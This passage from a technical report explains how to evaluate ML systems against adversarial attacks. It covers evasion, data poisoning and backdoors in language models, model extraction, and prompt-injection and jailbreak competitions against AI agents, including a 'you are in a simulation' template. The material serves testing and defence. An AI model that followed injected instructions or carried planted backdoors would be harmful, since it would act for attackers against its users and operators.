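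Carlini and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check for gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The problem was once widespread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them.

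A black-box result holds only for the stated number of queries and level of output detail. If an interface allows 100 queries a day per account, a tester might stop at 100 and report 85% accuracy. An attacker with ten accounts can make 1,000 queries on the first day, and the 85% figure doesn't measure accuracy under that many. The result also no longer holds if the vendor starts returning confidence scores.

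Hidden-box results are the most fragile because they depend on how well the tester guesses and on the model staying hidden. An adversary may capture a device, recruit an employee or learn which public model the developers started from. They can also learn about the model without inside access. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

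### The worst case or the likely attacker?

Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume an attacker who knows the system fully and takes as much time as needed, partly because secrets leak and partly because random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly.

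Apruzzese and colleagues reply that defenders have limited money and that real attackers use simple tricks. In July 2022, a commercial phishing detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20), none of which requires gradients.

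The finding is useful, but it has a serious gap because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A highly successful attack would have caused the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker made a page. In slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

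*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, arguing that outsiders can neither see a deployed model's gradients nor query it freely. This seems right for a detector built in-house, but an adversary may be able to buy a copy of a commercial one and practise attacks on it.

The cost of attacks may also protect AI systems less than it did in 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part of such attacks was engineering a tool to produce varied attacks. AI agents can now do some security engineering. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), agents with only black-box access found and validated vulnerabilities in an average of 61% of runs across ten web targets. Those targets were ordinary software,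 so the result is only suggestive evidence about attacks on AI.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Carlini and colleagues agree that a spam filter facing outsiders needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, and Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge. But a worst-case test does not automatically cover the likely attacker, because the inequality above holds only within a fixed limit on the attacker's changes. A white-box test that allows tiny changes to each pixel does not cover someone who crops the logo. Similarly, the sophisticated audio attack in the RAND study did less damage than plain static.

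### Testing several levels

An assessor with the resources should test at several levels of access and report the results together. Suppose two detectors both find 90% of vehicles when nobody attacks. The first finds 85% under hidden-box attack, 60% under black-box attack and 5% under white-box attack, while the second finds 55%, 52% and 50%. The first would look better if only the hidden-box test were run, but worse if only the white-box test were. Its performance depends heavily on secrecy, so its owner should spend money on guarding the weights and limiting queries. Secrecy does little to protect the second detector, so its owner would do better to improve the model.

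The value of inside access varies a lot between targets. In the RAND experiment on small photographs, secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. In the 2026 tests of security agents, the average success rate across the ten web targets was 88% with white-box access and 61% with black-box access. The agents succeeded every time on two targets at both levels of access, but on another their success rate fell from 100% with white-box access to 40% with black-box access. An average over many systems would therefore be a poor guide to how much secrecy protects any particular one.

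Testers can also vary the attacker's method on a single system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which changes to try, and a gradient-free version that picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best.

The tester's access can differ from the attacker's. A tester needs the model's weights to imitate an attacker who has them, but can ignore them to imitate one who doesn't. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators restricted to queries may run into rate limits that leave them with too few results for statistical significance. Safety filters can also hide the model's capabilities. A report should therefore state both kinds of access, so that readers can tell whether the tester chose not to run a white-box attack or was unable to.

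### An example of an access statement

For example, an insurer might use an AI assistant to read claims for damaged goods and decide whether to pay them. Staff check only claims above $2,000. The developers fine-tuned an open-weight language model on past claims, and a filter removes hidden text from attachments. The attacker wants the insurer to pay a false claim of less than $2,000. The assessors test the system against two versions of this attacker, an ordinary claimant and a claimant who has obtained leaked files.

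| Component | Ordinary claimant | Claimant with leaked files |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Has the public model; lacks the fine-tuned weights and system prompt | Has the fine-tuned weights, system prompt and preprocessing code |
| Knowledge of the data | Has 20 old claims of their own and the insurer's blank forms | Also has 5,000 of the past claims used for fine-tuning |
| Knowledge of the defence | Knows how the filter works | Knows how the filter works and has its code |
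| Number of queries | 10 claims in six months | 10 claims in six months; unlimited on a private copy |
| Detail of outputs | "Paid" or "refused", after five days | The same from the insurer; full probabilities from the private copy |
| Power to change things | Writes the text and attachments of their own claims | The same; cannot alter the insurer's copy of the model |

*Tester's access:* the complete system, including weights, on an isolated server.

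The assessment leaves out poisoning through insurance claims that later enter the training data, because the insurer has no plans to retrain the model. The assessors will reconsider this if that changes.

The test result is valid until the insurer changes the model or the filter, or starts giving instant decisions. Instant decisions would let a claimant learn from each refusal within seconds, so the assessors would have to raise the limit of ten claims and repeat the test.

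## Which attacks to test

The tester has to choose attacks that fit the access statement, which sets out what the attacker can do. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, recommend ranking attacks by the attacker's access in the threat model and the goal of the assessment. They want a specialist in attacks on machine learning to settle the details with people who know the mission.

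| Attack class | What the attacker changes | Stage | Harm | What a test must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input | Use | Wrong output on that input | Outputs on the same inputs with and without the change |
| Poisoning to degrade | Training data or the model | Training or retraining | Worse performance on everything | Accuracy before and after the poisoning |
| Targeted poisoning and backdoors | Training data or the model; for a backdoor, later an input too | Training, then use | Wrong output on chosen inputs | Outputs on the chosen inputs, or with and without the trigger |
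| Extraction | Nothing; sends queries | Use | A copy of the model | How often the copy agrees with the original |
| Inversion | Nothing; queries or inspects the model | Use | Leaked training data | Recovered records, checked against the real ones |
| Membership inference | Nothing; queries or inspects the model | Use | Disclosure that someone's record was in the training data | Correct identifications and false ones |
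| Attacks on availability | Inputs, training data or content the system reads | Either | A slow, costly or unusable system | Response time, cost and finished tasks |
| Prompt injection | Content the model reads | Use | A system that works for the attacker | Actions taken and data sent out |
| Jailbreak | The attacker's own prompt | Use | Output that the developer meant to block | Whether the output would help someone do harm |

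The classes overlap. An attacker can use prompt injection to leak private data, for example, or to make a system unusable.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

An evasion attack is a search for the most damaging change within a limit. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f_w(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

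Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. A tester can instead limit the overall size of the change or the number of pixels that change. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer $y'$ minimises $L(f_w(x+\delta), y')$ under the same limit.

The fast gradient sign method solves this problem approximately in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x), y))$$

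Every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The earlier attack on the toy vehicle detector used this method. That model was a plain sum, so its slopes were the same everywhere and no other change within the limit could have done more damage.

In a real network, the slopes change as the input changes, so a single long step can overshoot. For example, a model might take one sensor reading and output "vehicle" if its score is above zero. After a change of $\delta$ to the reading, the score is $0.3 - 200\delta + 25{,}000\delta^2$, and the limit on $\delta$ is 0.01. The score initially falls as $\delta$ rises, so the one-step attack adds the full 0.01. But the score there is 0.8, further from an error than the original 0.3. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.001 and recomputes the slope each time reaches $\delta = 0.004$, where the score is −0.1 and the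 model misses the vehicle.

The iterated form of the method works this way:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the input back within the limit if a step exceeds it. Researchers usually call this method projected gradient descent.

A one-step attack reveals a real weakness when it succeeds, but its failure is poor evidence of robustness. Bastian's face-recognition experiment used only the one-step method, although Bastian also demonstrated the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that had 39 attack modules at the time. The attack did substantial damage, and a stronger one might have done more. A reasonable minimum for a white-box test is an iterated attack from several random starting points, since a single search can get stuck.

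The tester also has to check that the change hasn't altered the correct answer. Changing "not bad" to "bad" in a film review alters its meaning, so a sentiment classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. According to Vassilev and colleagues, methods designed for images tend to produce infeasible examples in network security. A tester who counts traffic that no computer could send will overstate the risk to an intrusion detector.

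### Why accuracy tests miss poisoning

Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, and the damage is usually large enough to show up in ordinary measures such as precision and recall. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on a few inputs the attacker has picked. A backdoor changes the output on any input that contains a trigger, such as a patch on an image or a phrase in a prompt.

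A backdoored detector and a clean one can both find 95% of vehicles in a test set of 10,000 photographs if none of the photographs contains the trigger. Adding another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. With text triggers, for example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

The National Academies committee also said that testing every trigger is intractable. For backdoors meant to degrade overall performance, it wanted testers to simulate one, make the model fail and check that a monitor detects the failure. This is a sensible test of the monitor, but it cannot show that the delivered model is free of backdoors. Likewise, testers who search for triggers and find none should report that "we found no backdoor with these methods".

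The tester should find out early whether the system retrains on data that outsiders can influence. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases in which attackers relied on a system continuing to learn from new data after release: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. Smith and colleagues add routes that need no training data, such as swapping the saved model file or altering the threshold at which the system acts. An assessment that defines its scope by an attack's effect should include these routes.

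### How much poison to allow

A poisoning test needs an attack budget. Researchers used to set it as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models seem hard to poison, because even 0.1% of an enormous training set is a lot of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

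The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

The study tested only simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, according to Anthropic, the AI company that ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

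The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant for every kind of poison either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that depends on the percentage of poison. At 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. A tester should therefore report both the count and the percentage, and vary them separately where possible.

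### When clean data makes poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data creates a backdoor, though both ways of setting the budget are compatible with assuming that clean data is at worst harmless. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written for a user called Michael while under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

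Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a grading criterion, each under a prompt that asked for such gaming. Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, up from 4.3% before training. Replacing four-fifths of the examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that were never poisoned.

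Their explanation is that in poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together. The model has no way to tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and training tends to attach the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task break this tie, which leaves the trigger. A simple regression model gives the share $T$ of the behaviour that appears with the trigger:

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

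Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a $T$ of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%.

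Clarke and colleagues treat this formula as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why enough poison can work without clean data, as about 50,000 lists did in one of their models. Besides the image classifier, they tested two small language models and mostly used a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

Even so, the experiments are enough to show that testers cannot clear a batch of training data with the common shortcut of training a model on that batch alone. The batch may be harmless until the developers mix it with the rest. The test has to use the full mixture, or several realistic mixtures if the final one is unknown, and examine the model after its last stage of training.

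If the tester planted the backdoor and knows the trigger, the test should include prompts with the trigger, without it and with something similar. Similar prompts may also reveal a backdoor when the tester doesn't know the trigger. In the grading experiment, a prompt that resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, against 5.0% for the untrained model. This will not always work, since similar prompts rarely activated the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning.

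### Copying a model and recovering its data

Bastian's briefing uses "model inversion" both for reconstructing a model by probing it and for discovering characteristics of its training data. Smith and colleagues also put both in one class, "stealing". Vassilev and colleagues separate model extraction from three attacks on the data: reconstructing records, inferring whether a particular record was in the training set, and inferring general properties such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

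Separate classes are better for testing because a system can resist one of these attacks but not another. Differential privacy, for instance, adds noise during training to limit how much anyone can learn about a single record. This protects against reconstruction and membership inference but gives no guarantee against extraction. Someone who reads only that a system "resisted inversion" would not know whether the model, the data or both are safe.

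To test extraction, the tester builds a copy of the model within the query limit and measures how often it agrees with the original on new inputs. The copy does not need the same weights to be useful to a thief. An attacker who has a copy may also be able to use it to prepare attacks that would otherwise need grey-box or white-box access. If a copy built within the query limit agrees with the original 98% of the time, the tester should therefore not rely on black-box results alone.

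Testers need the real training data to judge whether an inversion attack has recovered any of it. Some attacks on face recognition produce an image typical of a person without recovering any photograph from the training set. With language models, testers can plant unique made-up strings, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the model later reproduces them.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference. Suppose a tester runs an attack on 1,000 patients whose records were in the training data and 1,000 whose records were not. If the attack correctly names 20 of the patients in the training data and labels everyone else as absent, it is right 51% of the time. That is barely better than chance, but the attack has exposed 20 people without wrongly naming anyone. The tester should therefore report how many members an attack identifies at a very low rate of false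 identifications.

### Availability, prompt injection and jailbreaks

An attack on availability can succeed even if every answer is correct. Vassilev and colleagues describe inputs that drive up a model's energy use and response time, and injected prompts that tell a model to carry out a long task before it answers. A test that records only right and wrong answers would miss both, so the tester also needs to log response times, computing resources used and the number of legitimate tasks the system finishes during the attack.

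Prompt injection and jailbreaks use some of the same techniques, but a jailbreak helps the user who writes it, while prompt injection through a web page or email often harms the user. The injected text might make an email assistant forward private messages or make a search assistant leave out certain sources.

Testers need different evidence for jailbreaks and injections. For a jailbreak, they examine the system's answer. The lack of a refusal does not prove that the attack succeeded, since the answer may be useless. For an injection, they also have to examine what the system did. An assistant could summarize an email well and also send the user's contact list to a stranger, so testers need records of every tool the assistant used and every address it contacted.

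Smith and colleagues also list "misuse", meaning harmful use of a working model, such as making deepfakes. This doesn't involve attacking the model, so a counter-AI assessment can leave it out unless the user first has to get past a restriction.

### The grid of access against attack

Bastian's briefing lays out each of its two missions on a grid, with rows for white-box, black-box and hidden-box access and columns for poisoning, evasion and inversion. A larger grid can include every class of attack and show what an assessment covered.

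A hypothetical customs office uses two AI models to screen parcels for weapons. An image model examines X-ray scans, and a language model compares each scan's contents with the sender's written declaration and outputs "match" or "mismatch". Officers open the parcels that either model flags. Every three months, the vendor retrains the image model on scans that the officers have labelled. The attacker is a smuggler. At the hidden-box level, the smuggler knows only that AI screens the parcels. At the black-box level, the smuggler has bought the same sealed machine. At the grey-box level, the smuggler also knows which public models the vendor started from. At the white-box level, the smuggler has leaked model weights.

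| Attack class | Hidden box | Black box | Grey box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Tested | Tested | Untested | Tested |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Extraction | Not applicable | Tested | Untested | Not applicable |
| Inversion and membership inference | Not applicable | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Availability | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
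| Prompt injection | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Jailbreaks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Marking an attack "not applicable" requires a reason based on the system or the attacker's access level. Extraction requires queries, which a hidden-box attacker cannot make, and it is pointless for someone who already has the weights. Inversion and membership inference require a model that the attacker can query or inspect. Jailbreaks do not apply because the language model outputs only one of two words.

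"Untested" means that the attack is possible but the team did not try it. In this example, the team planted a backdoor in a copy of the image model to see whether the office's acceptance checks would catch it. The team did not simulate a smuggler who sends odd but harmless parcels for months to influence the retraining. That attack needs hardly any knowledge of the model, so the three untested cells in the poisoning row deserve a prominent warning. A team under pressure may mark such cells "not applicable", which would hide a gap that the owner could pay to close.

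The team tested nine of the 21 cells that apply. This fraction is not a score, because some cells matter far more than others. A good white-box result can also count towards the cells to its left if it meets the conditions given earlier for comparing access levels.

### Coverage, strength and age

"Tested" could mean an afternoon with a one-step attack or a month of determined searching. A team with 40 working days could spread them evenly over the 21 cells, at just under two days each, and end up with weak evidence about everything. If it spent all 40 on white-box evasion, it could miss that a sentence in the customs declaration switches off the mismatch check.

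The triage suggested earlier for whole systems also works for cells. Assessors could spend perhaps ten days trying one simple attack in each cell that applies, and the other 30 on the few cells that matter most. If a simple attack succeeds nearly every time, the owner usually gains more from fixing the weakness than from testing a stronger attack.

To judge strength within a cell, the tester can keep adding effort until the success rate levels off. If doubling the number of search steps raises the success rate from 40% to 41%, the attack is probably close to its maximum. If the rate rises to 55%, the search was too short. For evasion attacks, the tester can also remove the limit on how much the image may be changed. The attacker could then replace the whole image, so success should approach 100%, and a much lower rate points to a fault in the attack.

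When one attack's success rate levels off, a second method is still worth trying because it may succeed on different inputs. Two attacks that each succeed on 30% of inputs may together succeed on anything from 30% to 60%. The second attack adds most when it works differently from the first, for instance by cropping an image instead of adjusting its pixels.

Testers can run a fixed set of prepared attacks or search for new ones against each system. Vassilev and colleagues list several public sets for jailbreaks, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and the AgentDojo framework for prompt injection. A fixed set has the same advantages and drawbacks as the standard tests discussed earlier, and developers can also train on it. Searching for new attacks is closer to what a determined adversary would do. Another model may write the attacks and revise them after each failure. This approach costs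 more, and two teams may get different results because one searched harder.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers can see it. The National Academies committee found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones, so a falling success rate on a public set may only mean that developers have defended against those particular attacks. To check, the tester can write new attacks using the same methods and run both sets. If the published attacks succeed 2% of the time and the new ones 30%, the published set no longer measures resistance to that kind of attack. The tester must not choose the new attacks by trying them on the system first, because that would bias the comparison against the system.

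Changes to the system can also make a set of attacks out of date. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluation results may change after further training or as a model's capabilities improve. A set written for a chatbot has no attacks that involve sending email, so it cannot cover the same model after someone connects it to an inbox. Old attacks are still worth keeping as a quick check after each update, because retraining can bring back a weakness the developers had fixed.

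## Proxy models and attacks that transfer

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can compute gradients on a different model, called a proxy model, and hope that the resulting attack also works on the original model. An attack prepared on one model and used on another is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks often succeed because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

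Bastian divides a transfer attack into three steps: the attacker builds a proxy, prepares the attack on it, and feeds the result to the deployed system.

An attacker can obtain a proxy model by training one on representative data, copying the target through its query interface, or using an existing pre-trained model, according to *Create Proxy AI Model*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of security techniques. Only copying requires contact with the target. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying as low to moderate in difficulty.

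In the second step, the attacker has white-box access to the proxy and can run any gradient attack on it. This happens on the attacker's own computers, so the target's owner may notice nothing until the third step.

### The transfer rate

Let $D$ be the set of test inputs that the target $f$ gets right when nobody attacks, and let $x_i'$ be the altered version of input $x_i$ that the attacker prepared on the proxy. The transfer rate is

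$$T = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } D \text{ for which } f(x_i') \neq y_i}{\text{number of inputs in } D}$$

The choice of denominator can change the result a lot. Suppose a target misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs before any attack. On the other 900, the attack fools the proxy 600 times. It fools the target on 300 of those 600 and on 30 of the remaining 300, so $T$ is 330/900, or 37%. A tester who leaves in the 100 photographs the target already got wrong may report 43%, which includes errors the attack didn't cause. A tester who counts only photographs that fooled the proxy will report 300/600, or 50%. That figure is valid for an attacker who can try many images on the proxy and use only those that work. Someone who has to get their own face past a camera has less choice, so 37% describes their chances better.

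Some published transfer rates are probably too high because they count images the target model would have misclassified without an attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks and calculated success rates as a share of all the adversarial examples. One basic attack had a success rate of 7.5% against ViT, an ordinary model, but 39.7% against a model trained to resist adversarial examples. The most likely explanation is that the hardened model misclassified more than a third of the images before any attack.

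### The face-recognition experiment

Bastian asked in a briefing how viable transfer attacks are when the adversary has no information about the deployed model. The slides use the term "black-box" for this level of access, which this report calls "hidden-box".

A face matcher compares a photograph with a reference image and decides whether they show the same person. The experiment used two neural networks of different designs. ResNet50 represented the deployed model and DenseNet121 represented the adversary's proxy. Both were trained to predict facial similarity, using separate parts of the training set of VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. The testers prepared attacks on DenseNet121 with the fast gradient sign method, fed them to ResNet50 and measured the results over 100,000 image pairs.

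Bastian reports a "substantial impact on performance", even though the proxy differed from the target in both structure and training data. Like the RAND experiment on small photographs, this result is evidence that secrecy alone does not make a model safe.

The briefing shows the result as a graph, with curves for benign input, malicious input and random performance, but has no numerical table. The text of the slides also omits the limit on how far each pixel could change. A reader therefore can't compare the damage with that in another experiment.

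The 100,000 pairs measure one combination of proxy, target and attack very precisely, but they don't show how much the result would vary with another proxy. The data also favoured the attacker somewhat, since two parts of one collection probably resemble each other more than an adversary's photographs would resemble a supplier's.

The choice of attack probably worked in the other direction, though not for the obvious reason. In a white-box test, an iterated attack is much stronger than the one-step method. Wang and colleagues' results show that this ranking can reverse when the attack has to transfer. They prepared attacks on a ResNet-50 image classifier using 1,000 images, with a limit of 16/255 of the brightness range on the change to each pixel. These are the percentages of images that each model then misclassified:

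| Attack | ResNet-50 (the proxy) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

The plain iterated attack fits the proxy so closely that it loses much of its effect on other models. MEF and OPS are iterated attacks designed to transfer. MEF searches for changes that still work if the image shifts slightly, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed copies. A face-recognition test using methods like these might have found far more damage than the briefing's one-step attack did, and a test using the plain iterated attack might have found less.

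### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an approximate answer for small changes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat{g}$ the same gradient for the proxy. If the attacker can make a change of overall size $\varepsilon$, the best choice on the proxy is to move in the direction of $\hat{g}$:

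$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|}$$

The target's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \delta \cdot g = \varepsilon \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length $\|g\|$ measures how sensitive the target is, whatever proxy the attacker uses. The cosine measures how well the proxy's gradient lines up with the target's. It equals 1 for a white-box attacker, who uses the target's own gradient.

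The toy vehicle detector from the start of the report shows how rough a proxy can be and still produce a working attack. The white-box attack on all 10,000 pixels lowered a photograph's score from 0.5 to −0.5. Suppose the attacker's proxy has the correct sign for only 80% of the weights. Then 8,000 pixel changes lower the score by 0.0001 each and 2,000 raise it by the same amount. The score falls by a net 0.6 to −0.1, and the detector misses the vehicle. With 70% correct, the score falls only to 0.1, and the detector still finds the vehicle.

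Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the proxy's loss varies when the attacker retrains the proxy on a different sample of similar data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may be exploiting a quirk of one training run. The loss varies less for simpler, smoother models, so they should make better proxies.

To test this, the researchers trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each in a simple and a complex version. They trained the targets and proxies on separate sets of 5,900 images. The simpler proxies produced evasion attacks that transferred better on average, and proxies trained on only 20% of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could add features to a program but not remove any.

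For poisoning attacks, by contrast, the best proxies were generally about as complex as the target. A tester who reuses an evasion proxy for poisoning may therefore underestimate the risk. The models were small by current standards, so the advantage of simple proxies may not hold everywhere. The formula, however, doesn't depend on a model's size.

A tester with white-box access can rank candidate proxies by how closely their gradients align with the target's, which takes much less time than running the attacks. An attacker who can't see the target's gradients can't measure this alignment.

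Attackers can also use several proxies together. A change that fools four models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a standard iterated attack prepared on ResNet-50 alone fooled two transformer models, ViT and Swin, 14.5% and 28.1% of the time. Preparing it on four proxies raised these rates to 32.2% and 65.3%. All four were convolutional networks, an older family of designs than transformers, so the gain did not require a proxy from the target's family.

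In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that adding more proxies continued to help, and reached a success rate above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. More proxies take more computing time, a trade-off that *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tries to reduce.

A tester should never count a model used to build the attacks as a transfer target, because doing so can inflate the average success rate. Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.8% over 13 models for the four-proxy attack, but four of those models are the proxies themselves. Leaving them out lowers the average to 52.2%.

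Transfer is harder when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. One attack in the comparison produced the chosen answer every time on the proxy but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16. Another, L2T, produced it 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, compared with 95.1% and 63.2% when any wrong answer would do. The person hiding from a watchlist therefore has an easier task than the traveller with a stolen passport, and an assessment should report transfer rates for the two goals separately.

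Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did not beat older ones, and that the papers introducing them had left out strong competitors. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) had already compared more than 30 methods to try to make such comparisons fairer. Testers should choose attacks based on comparisons like these, not on the newest paper's own results.

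### Transfer between language models and agents

Prompts to a language model often have no single correct answer $y$ to compare the output with. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines a jailbreak prompt as transferable if it induces harmful behaviour in a new model under a criterion fixed in advance, such as a safety classifier or human judgement. The criterion should be the same for the original model and the new one, or a difference between criteria may look like a difference in transfer.

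Much of the evidence on agents comes from public competitions. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran one with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Participants attacked 22 models working as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports more than 62,000 successful attacks out of about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people.

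The researchers then tried attacks that had worked on one model on the others. Attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. Related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer at 15–50%. A selected set of 4,700 attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. This is stronger evidence of transfer, since nobody could have adjusted the attacks to those two models during the contest.

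In a successor competition, participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, usually, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The researchers reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on each of 15 models. The success rate in these reruns ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

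In the competition itself, only 0.5% of attempts on Opus succeeded. That figure is a share of all attempts, including people's early failures, while the higher figure for Opus is a share of only the attacks that had already beaten some model, including a few that had beaten Opus.

Transfer rates varied widely between pairs of models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, highlights the same pattern.

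Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. They may be right, since one template, built on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Some of the 44 attacks may have beaten weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus, which would inflate their transfer rates.

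Weak proxies can still be useful against strong targets. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks optimised on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.9% on a small Gemma model. These rates aren't directly comparable with the competition's, because an automated search produced the jailbreaks and they did not have to hijack an agent. Even so, a tester shouldn't dismiss an open model as a proxy just because the target is more robust.

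Chance affects all of these figures, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. An attack that succeeded once can fail when repeated on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks did, although the Claude and GPT models had rerun success rates of at least 50%. If a set of attacks succeeds on 50% of reruns against its source and 40% against a new target, it has transferred rather well, which a report giving only the 40% would not show.

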